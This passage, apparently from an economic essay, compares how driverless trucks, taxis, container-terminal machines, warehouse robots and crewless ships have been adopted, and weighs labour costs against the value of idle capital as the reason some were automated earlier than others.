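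Two industry estimates disagree about whether lower labour costs are the main benefit. Miller and Price (2016), in *Autonomous Haul System Savings*, argue that the cost of drivers may have prompted the first fleets, but that the improvements iron ore miners reported far exceed the saving in labour. Pitts, in Skillings, gives an illustrative breakdown for a fleet of more than 40 trucks in a high-wage country. Of a 50-cent saving per tonne, 25 cents come from labour, 20 from fuel and maintenance, and five from higher productivity.

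Both could be right for their time. Australia's early fleets grew during a mining boom, when trucks and drivers were scarce and each extra hour was valuable. Pitts's figures describe a mature fleet in ordinary conditions. Neither is a measurement, but together with the calculation above, they suggest that the cost of idle machinery mattered most during the boom and that wages usually matter more.

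### Small trucks catch up

If expensive machines go first, large trucks should become driverless before small ones. That happened at first, when Komatsu's and Caterpillar's early systems ran on some of the largest trucks in the world. Growth then moved to China, where the trucks are much smaller.

| GlobalData's count of autonomous haul trucks | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 |
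| Australia | 927 | 1,024 |
| Other countries | 591 | 718 |
| World | 2,080 | 3,832 |

China accounted for 87% of the increase. Mining Technology, which published the 2025 figures, reports that one Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, had 420 trucks, more than all of BHP, the largest operator outside China.

The counts are imprecise. Leonida notes that the 2024 total includes trucks that were ready for autonomy as well as those already running autonomously. S&P Global (2023) cited a GlobalData count of 975 trucks in Australia in May 2023, higher than the July 2024 figure, so GlobalData probably changed what it counted. A Chinese coal industry official gave a much higher number for China. *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues) quotes the official as saying that the country's open-pit coal mines had 88 autonomous vehicles in 2020 and over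 4,000 five years later.

Newer totals from suppliers are higher still. *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar* (Edstrom, 2026) puts the installed fleet of EACON, a Chinese supplier, at about 3,500 trucks in September 2026. CiDi had more than 1,700 vehicles in July, and Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large truck in April. Caterpillar had 690 at the end of 2024, according to CCE Online News. These add up to about 6,900, so the worldwide total has probably already passed GlobalData's forecast for 2030, even if some of the trucks have been retired.

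Many of the Chinese trucks carry about 90 tonnes. The 100 electric trucks that started work together at the Yimin coal mine each carry that load, according to China Daily's *Electric trucks make mining safer in China* (2025), and Skillings reports that an order for 800 trucks in Xinjiang includes a model in the same class. Komatsu's 1,000th truck, by contrast, carries 290 tonnes. Chinese suppliers seldom publish prices, but their "wide-body" trucks use many parts from ordinary heavy road trucks and probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars each, a small fraction of the price of the largest trucks.

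Counting trucks exaggerates the shift. If every Chinese truck in the 2025 count carried 90 tonnes and every other truck carried 290, China's 55% of the trucks would have had only 27% of the carrying capacity. Fleets of large trucks are also still more automated. Nordqvist, citing Reuters, reports that about 10% of China's mining trucks are driverless, compared with about 90% of Rio Tinto's. But Australian wages are much higher, so the cost of drivers could explain this gap as easily as the cost of trucks.

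Government policy may also have caused China's growth. In 2020, eight departments issued guidelines for automating coal mines, and Chen and colleagues describe years of tighter safety rules that pushed mines to adopt new technology. If drivers' pay were all that mattered, low wages should have slowed adoption in China.

### Why a cheaper truck can gain more

Malykhanov and Vosloo (2024), in *Simulating the Economics of Autonomous Haulage for Mining Trucks*, compared two sizes of truck at one hypothetical North American mine, so differences between countries don't affect the comparison. They did the study for Pronto, an American company that converts trucks to drive themselves. They ran 924 simulations with different numbers of trucks and excavators, at three depths of pit, and chose the best fleet for each case. They calculated the mine's net present value, which is what its future profits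 are worth today. The table sets the value with staffed 100-ton trucks at 100.

| | With drivers | Autonomous | Gain from autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-ton trucks | 100 | 123 | 23% |
| 40-ton trucks | 91 | 131 | 44% |

When the trucks had drivers, the small ones were the worse choice. They cost less to buy and maintain, but the mine needed many more of them, and the extra wages and congestion outweighed the saving. Autonomy removed most of the wages. It also reduced congestion, because the trucks no longer drove at uneven speeds or stopped for breaks. The small trucks were also much cheaper to convert.

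Most of the difference comes from the number of drivers. Carrying 1,000 tons at once takes ten of the large trucks or 25 of the small ones. At four and a half people per truck, the large fleet needs 45 people and the small fleet about 112. The small fleet therefore uses two and a half times as much labour per ton of capacity, and autonomy removes most of that labour. Capital intensity per operator predicts the wrong order here, because the small trucks have less capital per driver but gain more from autonomy.

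It may also reverse cause and effect. Mines bought huge trucks partly so that each driver could move more rock. Without drivers, that reason disappears, and a fleet of cheaper trucks can be the better investment. The price of a mine's machines therefore depends on how much its operators cost. A list of the most expensive machines partly shows where owners had already reduced their need for labour.

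The study used a hypothetical mine, and Pronto, which commissioned it, would benefit from a result that favours small trucks. The final advantage of small autonomous trucks over large ones is also modest, at about 7%. The finding that small trucks gain more from autonomy is more reliable, because it would hold for any mine that needs more drivers to move the same rock with smaller trucks.

Quarries and large mines roughly fit the comparison proposed earlier between a site that works only by day and one that never stops. Caterpillar began selling driverless trucks to large mines in 2013 but announced its first deployment in a quarry, at Luck Stone's Bull Run plant in Virginia, about a decade later. Leonida quotes a Caterpillar executive who contrasted the quarry's four trucks, which work ten hours a day, with mines that run more than 100 trucks around the clock. The mines automated first,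 though a theory based only on idle capital would predict the reverse, because the quarry's trucks stand idle for longer. The mines had more drivers to replace per truck.

The comparison is imperfect because the quarry is also much smaller. A radio network and control room cost nearly as much for four trucks as for 40. One Chinese cement company has spent about $8.6 million since 2020 on digital systems and automation at a quarry with eight driverless trucks, according to Chen and colleagues. That is more than $1 million per truck, although the total includes other systems. The fixed cost per truck falls if a supplier can serve many quarries with one standard system. Heidelberg Materials, a building materials company, has agreed to put Pronto's system on more than 100 trucks across its sites over three years. If small day-only quarries now automate quickly as the system gets cheaper, idle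 hours may matter more than the first 18 years of driverless mining suggest.

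## Trucks and container terminals: same task, different costs

Unlike mines, sand deliveries to oil wells let us compare how soon the same truck is automated on private and public roads. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Kodiak's system has driven trucks with nobody in the cab since December 2024 for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to wells in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. Kodiak still had observers in its highway trucks in September 2026. The trucks cost about the same in both places and drivers' pay is broadly similar, so cost doesn't easily explain the gap of nearly two years.

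### One developer, two kinds of road

Atlas began with a 21-mile route. Heavy Duty Trucking quoted Atlas's supply chain chief as saying that traffic on the region's private roads averages under 20 miles an hour. Slow traffic makes the oilfield an easier place to drive. It also makes mistakes less dangerous, because a truck at 65 miles an hour has over ten times the kinetic energy it has at 20. The comparison counts against cost as the explanation, but it can't show whether easier driving or less dangerous mistakes is the right one.

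Lack of practice on highways doesn't explain the delay. Kodiak had been hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with safety drivers for five years before the oilfield service started, and by September 2026 it had logged more than 3.5 million autonomous miles on that route. By then, the company said, its trucks were completing the 219-mile trip without the observer taking control. It kept the observers while it finished its safety case and plans to remove them by the end of 2026.

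Atlas Energy Solutions had 28 driverless trucks in its oilfield fleet at the end of March 2026 and expects to use public roads by early 2027 (IMPO, *Atlas Energy to Quadruple Its Frac Sand-Hauling Autonomous Truck Fleet*, 2026). The fleet had grown to 35 trucks by the end of June, and the company plans to have 100 by mid-2027 (Atlas Energy Solutions, 2026).

The cost of idle trucks may have contributed a little to the switch to driverless ones, because a truck that shuttles sand over short distances can work at any hour. FleetOwner's *40,000 driverless hours and counting* describes the trucks as running 24 hours a day, seven days a week, but they can't have been doing paid work all that time. From April to June alone, 28 trucks had about 61,000 hours available, while the whole service had logged only a little over 40,000 paid hours since it began. Even if all those paid hours fell in that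 quarter, the trucks would have been earning money only about two-thirds of the time.

### What a driver costs

The table compares four vehicles that do similar driving. Only the driver's share for highway trucks comes from a cost survey, and the other entries are rough.

| Vehicle | Price | Driver's share of cost | Legal limit for one driver | Present use with drivers | Driverless in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
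| Highway truck | $150,000 to $200,000 | 44% | 11 hours' driving, then 10 off duty | About a fifth of the year | A handful in July |
| Oilfield sand truck | Similar | Similar | The same on public roads | Often day and night | 35 in June |
| Terminal tractor | $100,000 to $150,000 | Probably higher | Mostly set by shift agreements | One to three shifts | Fleets at some ports |
| Taxi | $30,000 to $50,000, more with sensors | Often over half | Local rules, often 10 to 12 hours | One or two shifts | About 4,000 at Waymo |

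Taxis and terminal tractors were automated before highway trucks, as would be expected if the driver's share of cost determined the order. If the price of the vehicle determined it, highway trucks would have come before taxis.

The best cost figures for highway trucks come from the American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body, which surveys carriers every year. FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* (2026) gives the institute's cost breakdown for 2025.

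| Cost | Dollars per mile | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's wages and benefits | 1.028 | 44% |
| Fuel | 0.482 | 21% |
| Truck | 0.283 | 12% |
| Repair and maintenance | 0.215 | 9% |
| Trailer | 0.121 | 5% |
| Insurance | 0.106 | 5% |
| Tyres, tolls and permits | 0.101 | 4% |
| Total | 2.336 | 100% |

The driver costs more than three and a half times as much as the truck. With the trailer included, capital is about 28% of the combined cost of capital and labour. In the simple shift-work model, that share is too small to justify a second shift if wages for the extra hours are 50% higher, but large enough if they are 25% higher. So we should expect many trucks to have only one driver and to stand idle while that driver rests.

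Trucks stand idle much of the time. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) reports that the average truck drives 85,991 miles a year. At 50 miles an hour, that is about 1,720 hours of driving, or a fifth of the hours in a year.

Trucks spend some of the remaining time waiting for freight rather than for a driver. J. J. Keller's *Cuts were made but still costs rise* (2026) reports that carriers left 10% of their trucks "unseated", meaning that no driver was assigned to them. ATRI explains that many trucks stayed parked because there was too little freight. Software that could drive those trucks would not have put them to work.

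### Driving past the legal limit

Fung (2026) notes in *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* that American truck drivers must stop after 11 hours at the wheel. They then need ten hours off duty before driving again, and they must take a half-hour break after eight hours of driving. In the European Union the usual daily driving limit is nine hours.

A 1,000-mile trip at 60 miles an hour takes about 16.7 hours of driving. A human driver covers 660 miles in the first 11 hours of driving, rests for ten hours and then finishes the trip. Including a half-hour break, the trip takes a little over 27 hours. A driverless truck that stops for half an hour to refuel takes about 17 hours.

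Those ten hours may matter a great deal to a customer with fresh food to deliver, but the idle truck itself costs very little. By ATRI's figures, the average truck costs about $24,000 a year to own, or $2.80 an hour, so ten idle hours cost $28. The driver's pay and benefits for the same trip come to $1,028.

The gain over a year could be larger than the gain on a single trip, because trucks also stand still while their drivers are at home or on holiday. Aurora has said its trucks could cover twice the industry's average yearly mileage. AllInvestView's *Aurora Innovation Inc. Class A Common Stock* reports that the Aurora trucks working for Werner, a large American carrier, averaged more than 4,000 miles a week. At that pace, they would cover about 2.4 times the industry average over a full year.

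But the owner must pay for the software. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that Aurora aims to charge carriers that own their trucks more than 85 cents a mile. The table shows what such a carrier would save at 85 cents if it needed half as many trucks and each covered twice the usual distance.

| Cost per mile | With one driver | Driverless, twice the miles | Saving |
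|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, or Aurora's fee | $1.03 | $0.85 | $0.18 |
| Truck | $0.28 | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| Total | $1.31 | $0.99 | $0.32 |

The carrier saves about $55,000 a year on each driverless truck, and over 40% of that comes from running the truck during hours when it would otherwise sit idle. Aurora's price makes idle capital matter much more to the carrier, because most of the money saved on the driver goes to Aurora.

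This estimate probably overstates the cost of idle capital. It assumes that a truck lasts as many years at double the mileage, but buyers of used trucks care a lot about mileage. If a truck wears out strictly by the mile, the carrier saves only on the required return, which is under a third of the capital charge for the hypothetical $150,000 tractor. The truck saving would then fall from 14 cents to about four cents.

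Carriers can already use these hours by having two drivers share a cab, one sleeping while the other drives, because the rules limit the driver's hours rather than the truck's. They mostly do this for urgent freight, which suggests that an ordinary truck's idle hours are rarely worth a second driver's wage.

The first routes also fit the idle-capital theory badly. Aurora and Kodiak both started with Dallas to Houston, which a driver can cover there and back within the 11-hour limit, with hours to spare. The theory would predict an early start on longer routes, where a single driver has to stop for the night. Aurora later added a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso, but even that takes only about ten hours at 60 miles an hour. Developers seem to have started where they could most easily test the trucks and prove them safe, and moved towards more profitable routes later.

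Aurora had only 25 trucks operating in late July 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026), and just a handful were the new model that runs with nobody in the cab. It planned to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year. Much of the 440,000 miles it had driven by June doesn't count as autonomous control because observers were on board.

### Who gains when trucks are better used

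An older technology, the on-board computer, shows which owners benefit when a truck does more work. American carriers began installing these computers in the late 1980s. The simpler kind, the trip recorder, logged speed, braking and engine faults for managers to read once the truck returned to base. The advanced kind also sent the truck's position to the dispatcher, who assigns trucks to loads, and let the dispatcher message the driver.

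The economist Thomas Hubbard measured the effect in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003), using two government surveys of truck owners that covered about 36,000 tractors in 1992 and 23,000 in 1997. Owners reported how far each truck had travelled, how much of that distance it ran empty and how many weeks it had been in use. The share of tractors with advanced computers rose from 11% in 1992 to 25% in 1997.

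A simple comparison would mislead, because owners may have put computers in the trucks they already expected to use most. Hubbard therefore split a truck's yearly output in two:

Loaded miles in a year = loaded miles per shift in use × number of shifts in use

Better information should raise the first term, while an owner's preference for certain trucks would mostly raise the second. The surveys recorded weeks of use but not shifts, so Hubbard used the trucks' ages to estimate how the two were related. Old trucks go out less often than new ones, but they can carry freight about as far on the days they are used. He could therefore use the declines in weeks and miles with age to estimate how many extra shifts an extra week of use implied.

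In 1997, trucks with advanced computers covered 13% more loaded miles for each shift they were in use than trucks with no computer. Chicago Booth's *The Wireless Revolution* compares this to an extra 200-mile delivery per truck each week. Trip recorders raised loaded miles by only about 2%. They helped managers check on drivers but didn't give dispatchers information in time to act on it, so most of the advanced computers' gain came from better dispatching. Since a quarter of trucks had the advanced computers, the industry gained about 3.3%, which Hubbard valued at $16 billion a year.

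About three-quarters of the improvement was in trucks that hauled ordinary trailers over long distances. A tanker or a local delivery truck usually has its work arranged well in advance, but a truck that takes general freight from Chicago to Dallas may have no load for the way back until the dispatcher finds one, often with a few hours' notice. Finding a load is much easier when the dispatcher knows exactly where the truck is.

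The owners who gained most from the technology had trucks whose next load was uncertain, and these were probably not the most expensive trucks. ATRI notes that carriers with specialised equipment tend to pay more for their trailers, yet Hubbard found that such equipment accounted for little of the gain. Price was a poor predictor of which owners benefited from better use of their equipment, even though the technology worked in every truck.

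The study compares different trucks in the same year, so the gain may come from well-run carriers that bought computers early and would have found more loads without them. Hubbard found no gain in 1992, when many firms already had the devices. Chicago Booth attributes the delay to the time firms needed to adapt their software and learn to use the information, much as AT&T had to reorganise around the dial telephone.

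The study shows that a truck's output depends heavily on finding freight. A driverless truck can leave at three in the morning, but its owner benefits only if there is a load to collect. Every truck in the study had a driver, so it provides no direct evidence of the value of removing one.

### Taxis with nobody in them

Waymo's taxis have a similar problem. Its roughly 4,000 cars drive 50 million miles a quarter, or about 140 miles per car per day. New York's yellow cabs, which two drivers often share, have typically covered about 190. Waymo's cars aren't limited by how long a driver can work, but they don't appear to drive more than the cars in a busy human-driven taxi fleet.

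Much of that driving also earns nothing. Ben Hubbard, who writes about driverless vehicles, found that Waymo's mileage in California rose 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while its rides fell 3%. The share of miles with no rider rose from 41% to 48%. He suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or sent them to prepare new areas, but the state's data don't show which. An empty mile costs little without a driver to pay, so a fleet owner has less reason to avoid it. High mileage is therefore weak evidence that autonomy has put idle machinery to productive use.

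The saving in labour is much clearer. Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in California. At 140 miles a day, that is about two stops every three days. Even if each stop took five minutes of somebody's time, help would average under four minutes a day per car, compared with a driver's whole shift. Cleaning, charging and repairs also need staff, but a human-driven taxi needs most of that work too.

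### Cranes, carriers and lashers

Container terminals, like mines, have cheap and expensive machines on the same closed site. A ship-to-shore crane lifts a container off the ship, a vehicle carries it across the yard, and a yard crane places it in a stack, where it stays until a truck or train takes it inland. Before the ship-to-shore crane can start, dockworkers called lashers release the steel rods and locks that hold the containers in place. The prices below are approximate.

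| Job | Equipment price | Task | Control at automated terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading the ship | $10 million to $15 million per crane | Gripping and landing boxes on a ship that moves | Operator in a cab or at a remote desk |
| Stacking in the yard | $2 million to $4 million per crane | Placing boxes in surveyed rows | Mostly autonomous |
| Carrying across the yard | $100,000 to $1 million per vehicle | Short trips on closed roads | Autonomous at many |
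| Lashing | Hand tools | Climbing, reaching and loosening stiff metal parts | People almost everywhere |

Price again predicts the wrong order. The most expensive machine still has an operator, while the vehicles below it can drive themselves. Those vehicles were also among the earliest autonomous machines in heavy industry. The ECT Delta terminal in Rotterdam opened in 1993 with driverless carriers and automatic stacking cranes, 15 years before Rio Tinto began testing driverless haul trucks. The carriers kept to fixed routes, as the early mine trucks did, and navigated by markers buried in the ground.

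The ship-to-shore cranes at the Altenwerder terminal in Hamburg, which date from 2002, each have two trolleys. An operator controls the one that reaches over the ship and sets the container on a platform partway along the crane. The other automatically picks up the container and lowers it onto a driverless vehicle. Both trolleys are part of the same crane, so the crane's price can't explain why only one has an operator. The operator's trolley has the harder task because the ship moves and the platform doesn't, which is good evidence that difficulty matters.

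The cost of idle equipment gives an owner little reason to remove a ship-to-shore crane's operator, because the crane stands idle mainly when there is no ship beside it, and busy terminals already pay crews to work at night when there is one. Lashing, by contrast, ties up almost no equipment, but it needs many well-paid people and is dangerous, so automating it could save a lot of money. Automation of lashing has hardly begun, probably because the work is still hard for robots.

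### Faster terminals or fewer dockworkers

If owners automated terminals to get more out of expensive cranes, automated terminals should handle more containers an hour. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. It saw lower labour costs as the more likely benefit.

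A 2018 survey by the consultancy McKinsey supports the same conclusion. Operating costs at automated terminals were 15% to 35% lower, but productivity was also 7% to 15% lower. If a crane unloads 10% fewer containers an hour, the ship waits 11% longer. The shipping line bears much of the cost of that delay, so a terminal can profit from saving wages even if its slower cranes hold up a far more expensive ship.

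The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2024 that all ten of the country's largest container ports used some automation. At most of them, this meant technology such as automatic gates and tracking software. Only a few terminals had driverless equipment. The operators and other groups it consulted reported varied effects on performance, so the report doesn't show that automation makes American ports faster.

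Two 2022 studies of the automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach reached opposite conclusions about jobs. The Economic Roundtable, a research group commissioned by the dockworkers' union, estimated that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, whose study was funded by the employers' association, found that dockworkers' paid hours had grown by about 31% at the automated terminals, compared with 14% at the others. Both can be right, because a terminal that needs fewer hours of work per container can still need more hours in total if it attracts enough extra cargo. The second study therefore gives some support to the idea that owners automate to grow, although a terminal rebuilt from scratch would probably have gained traffic anyway.

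The strongest recent evidence for speed comes from China, where state media have reported record runs of about 60 containers an hour per crane at Qingdao's automated terminal. That is roughly double the average for a good conventional crane, but a new terminal can do much better than usual with one large, well-planned ship. Still, these results suggest that automated terminals were slow partly because of early software and poor planning, and that the Forum's finding may not last.

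### What dockworkers' contracts allow

American ports provide a rough test of whether rules or costs determine where automation happens. Dockworkers on both coasts earn high wages and use similar machines, but they belong to different unions with different contracts. In 1960 the West Coast union agreed to let employers mechanise in return for about $29 million in pay guarantees and early retirement benefits. Its contracts have explicitly allowed automated cargo equipment since 2008, and the American terminals with driverless yard vehicles are on that coast, in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

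Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and automation was one of the main disputes. Their new contract, which runs until 2030, raises wages by about 62% and bars equipment that works without any human involvement. Employers can still introduce semi-automated cranes if they protect jobs. At some terminals in Virginia and New Jersey, cranes stack containers by themselves, but a remote operator guides the last step of loading a truck. People still drive the yard vehicles at these terminals.

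The contract seems to determine whether those drivers stay, since neither the cost nor the difficulty of the job differs much between the coasts. The comparison is imperfect, though, because West Coast ports also had more room and more Asian trade to justify rebuilding.

High wages make it more profitable to replace dockworkers, but wages are often high because the union is strong enough to prevent that. The 62% rise increases the saving from automation, while the contract forbids full automation. China, where dockworkers earn much less and have no independent union, has built more automated terminals than any other country. A forecast based only on operators' pay would wrongly place China behind countries with higher wages.

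### A million cheap robots

Warehouse robots are the clearest case of autonomy spreading without expensive machines. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, about 260 times the number of driverless mining trucks GlobalData counted that month. Many are low, wheeled machines that slide under a shelf and carry it to a worker who picks out the goods. Each probably costs at most tens of thousands of dollars.

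Most warehouse robots recovered no idle machine hours, because they replaced walking, which takes up much of a warehouse worker's day, rather than an earlier machine that stood idle. The robots could be simple because they drive on a flat floor that people normally stay off, and one control system can direct thousands of them. Sharing the software across so many robots makes autonomy cheap per robot. This case fits the full yearly gain as a predictor, since the labour saving is large and the system cost is small, but it doesn't fit the idea that autonomy begins with costly idle assets.

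### Cost against the other explanations

The table sets out how each comparison bears on the cost view, including both wages and idle capital.

| Comparison | For the cost view | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kodiak's trucks on private and public roads | Short oilfield shuttles can run at any hour | Similar trucks and pay, but a gap of nearly two years |
| Taxis and highway trucks | The driver is a larger share of a taxi's cost | Longer hours matter more for trucks, which came later |
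| On-board computers in trucks | Owners gained from using trucks more fully | Gains depended on finding loads, not on the truck's price |
| Machines in a container terminal | Automation mainly saves wages | The costliest crane keeps its operator |
| East and West Coast ports | Employers offered money for the right to automate | Similar costs, but different contracts and different machines |
| Warehouse robots | Large labour saving at a low cost per robot | Almost no idle capital to recover |

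Wages predict where AI takes over first better than idle capital does in nearly every row, but they fail to predict the largest gap, between mines and highways. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers, and employing them costs about $180 billion a year at ATRI's figures. If each of the world's roughly 50,000 mine haul trucks could save $320,000 a year in wages, the total would be $16 billion. That saving per truck is the Australian estimate and is too high for most countries. A supplier looking only at market size would have automated highway trucks first.

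Suppliers have spent heavily on driverless highway trucks. Transport Topics reports that Aurora spent $211 million on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $2 million. The prospect of replacing so many drivers attracted funding for a decade of this work, but mines and oilfields still had driverless trucks years before highways did.

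## Ships: costly assets with small crews

A merchant ship carries enough people to sail day and night, so removing them would save wages but add very few working hours. A highway truck, by contrast, stops when its driver has to rest. Shipping is therefore a good test of whether AI first takes over the most expensive machines or those that would gain the most working hours. A very large container ship can cost more than $200 million and often has a crew of 20 to 25. If price alone decided the order, such ships would have been among the first machines to lose their operators.

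Small uncrewed craft already survey the seabed and inspect pipelines, but *Autonomy Offshore* (Reiner, 2026) describes crewless ocean crossings by large cargo ships as a longer-term challenge for regulators and engineers.

### What a bulk carrier costs

MUNIN, a European research project that ran from 2012 to 2015, studied whether a bulk carrier could cross the ocean without a crew. In *Quantitative assessment*, Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues (2015) began with the costs of a conventional ship, 230 metres long, with about 20 people on board. They added up 25 years of these costs, discounted at 8% a year.

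| Cost over 25 years | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 82.4 | 52% |
| Capital | 34.0 | 21% |
| Port calls | 16.1 | 10% |
| Crew | 10.5 | 7% |
| Maintenance, insurance, stores and administration | 15.4 | 10% |
| Total | 158.4 | 100% |

Maintenance, including dry docking, averages about $690,000 a year, compared with $945,000 for the crew. Seafarers on international routes earn little compared with workers in Australian mines. Under the pay scale used for these figures, an able seaman earns about $1,800 a month.

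The fuel share depends on an assumed oil price of $125 a barrel. Öko-Institut's *Impact of Slow Steaming* cites an older breakdown for a larger, ten-year-old bulk carrier at 2005 prices, in which capital was 42% of costs and voyage costs, including fuel, were 40%. Operating costs, which include the crew, were 14% of the total in that breakdown and 16% in the MUNIN estimate, so the crew is a small expense in both.

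Capital makes up 76% of the MUNIN ship's combined cost of capital and labour. In the simple shift-work model with a 50% wage premium, night work pays once that share passes a third, so the theory correctly predicts that ships sail at night. The ship spends 120 days a year loading, unloading or queuing for a berth, but its crew is already on board during that time, so its utilisation gap is close to zero.

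Kretschmann and colleagues assumed that autonomy would add no productive time. Better monitoring might prevent some breakdowns, but with nobody to make repairs at sea the ship would need longer in dock, and they treated the two effects as equal. Autonomy might even lead owners to use their ships less intensively, by sailing more slowly. Slow sailing saves a lot of fuel but lengthens each voyage, which adds to crew wages. MUNIN's *Final Report Summary* gives avoiding those extra wages as one reason a crewless ship seemed attractive.

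### The crewless version

The MUNIN ship would sail itself only on the open ocean, and a crew would board to take it in and out of port. Its software would combine radar and camera images to keep a lookout, and change course to avoid collisions and bad weather. Each operator on shore would monitor six ships. The researchers tested prototypes of the software, mostly in simulators, but never sent a crewless ship to sea.

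The table puts their results into the gain formula used for the haul truck.

| Item | Value over 25 years, $ million |
|---|---|
| Crew costs saved | +10.5 |
| Control centre, and maintenance staff in port | −2.8 |
| Crews that board for port calls | −3.2 |
| **Labour saving** | **+4.5** |
| Extra hours | 0 |
| Higher building cost | −3.4 |
| **Gain from removing the crew alone** | **+1.1** |
| Fuel saved by redesigning the ship | +5.9 |
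| **Total gain** | **+7.0** |

About 84% of the gain comes from building a ship without living quarters. Such a ship is 7.6% lighter and meets less wind resistance, so its main engine burns 3% to 4% less fuel. But by the study's figures, more than half of the fuel saving, about $3.3 million, comes from no longer powering the crew's air conditioning, kitchen and lighting. The team's revised estimate, published in 2017, put the total gain at only $4.3 million.

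The choice of fuel could turn the $7 million gain into a loss of nearly $30 million. Most ships then burned heavy fuel oil, which needs heating and cleaning on board. MUNIN's engineers preferred a cleaner distillate for an engine room with nobody in it, but distillate cost 64% more in the study. If conventional ships had to burn distillate too, the crewless ship would gain $8.5 million.

Since 2020, international sulphur limits have led most ships to use more expensive fuel, which narrows the crewless ship's disadvantage. Much of that fuel is still a heavy blend that needs treatment on board, so the engineering problem remains. Oil has also cost less than $125 a barrel for most of the time since the study, so the redesigned ship's fuel saving is worth less.

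The estimate leaves out accidents, and MUNIN's own reports differ on how much unmanned ships would reduce them. Kretschmann and colleagues describe a slightly lower risk, while MUNIN's final summary says collisions and sinkings could fall about tenfold, mainly because software doesn't get tired. Accident risk matters because removing the crew alone gains only about $100,000 a year. One extra sinking in every 330 years of operation would cancel that gain, even if the owner lost only the price of the ship.

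These figures help to explain why mines automated before shipping did. Automating the ship would save about $420,000 a year in labour, or 1.2% of its price. Automating the Australian haul truck saves about $320,000 a year in wages, or over 5% of its price. Mines can also convert the trucks they already have. MUNIN's *New Ship Designs for Autonomous Vessels* concludes that converting an existing bulk carrier would cost too much for the benefit. A shipowner therefore has to wait for the next new ship, and ships last about 25 years.

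A shortage of seafarers could create the idle hours that shipping now lacks. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, cites a 2021 forecast that the industry would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026. The bulk carrier's capital costs about $8,700 a day, so losing 12 days a year because an officer was missing would waste as much money as removing the crew would gain.

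### What crews do besides steering

In *A task-based analysis of the economic viability*, Kooij, Kana and Hekkenberg (2021) studied a 135-metre container ship that sails between Belfast and Antwerp with a crew of 11. They sorted the crew's work into ten groups of tasks, including mooring, navigation, engine maintenance and tightening the lashings on containers. Then they removed the tasks in stages and calculated how many people the remaining tasks would need.

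| Tasks removed so far | Most people needed at any time | Crew cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% |
| Navigation in open water | 9 | 5.7% |
| Also mooring, deck maintenance, cargo lashing, port watch and paperwork | 3 | 48.3% |
| Also navigation near shore and refuelling | 2 | 66.6% |
| Also engine maintenance | 0 | 100% |

Software that can steer a ship across open water by itself saves less than 6% of the crew's cost, because the ship still needs nine people when it arrives in port. Much of the next saving can come from changes that don't need AI. Steel frames can hold the containers in place, machines on the quay can moor the ship, and workers can paint the hull during the ship's yearly days out of service.

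Kooij and colleagues found that the first three stages would be profitable, although the third might bring no gain beyond the second. Whether the last stage, a ship with no crew, would be profitable depends on the engine. A single large diesel needs frequent attention, and if it fails the ship drifts. With three smaller diesel generators, the ship could still reach port after one broke down, and the study found that a crewless ship of this kind was still worth building. Fuel cells need less attention, but they cost about ten times as much as a diesel engine and made the crewless ship clearly unprofitable.

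The crew also has to deal with emergencies, sometimes days away from help. A driverless truck with a fault can usually pull over and wait for a mechanic, but a burning ship needs someone to put the fire out. MUNIN lists fire, engine breakdown and cyberattack as the risks that still caused concern.

A crewless ship has to navigate, and its diesel engine has to run for weeks without anyone touching it. Someone who considered only navigation would probably rate ships as easy to automate, because the open ocean is mostly empty and autopilots have held a course for decades. They would then take the late arrival of crewless ships as strong evidence that cost or regulation was to blame, even if the engine was the real obstacle.

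### Engine rooms with nobody in them

Engineers have already handed over part of this work to automatic systems. Shipowners began leaving engine rooms unattended at night in the 1960s. Sensors monitor temperatures and pressures. If something goes wrong, the control system starts a standby pump or slows the engine, and an alarm wakes the duty engineer. On the conventional ship in the MUNIN study, engineers usually work in the engine room only by day.

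This is autonomous control for a few hours at a time, using older automation that follows fixed rules. It added no sailing hours, because ships already sailed at night. It spread because owners needed fewer engineers on watch, and those they kept could do maintenance during the day. It also carried little risk, since someone who could fix a problem was asleep a few decks above.

Kretschmann and colleagues considered the same change on the bridge. Staff on shore would watch the ship at night, and the number of officers on board would fall from four to two. Each year the owner would save $112,000 in crew costs and pay $31,000 for the shore staff. Over 25 years the difference is worth $859,000, so the change would be profitable if the navigation system cost less than that. Kooij and colleagues assumed that an open-water system would cost €80,000 and last five years. That figure is rough because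 it comes from a project in which ships follow a leader, but even a system costing several times as much would leave a profit.

Ships nevertheless keep someone on the bridge all night. International collision rules require a proper lookout at all times, and lawyers on the MUNIN project could not say definitively whether cameras and software would meet that requirement. Unlike an unattended engine room, which mainly endangers its own ship, an unattended bridge also endangers other ships. Leaving the bridge unattended would save only about half a percent of the ship's yearly costs, which may be too little to make owners press for a change.

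### Autonomous ships in 2026

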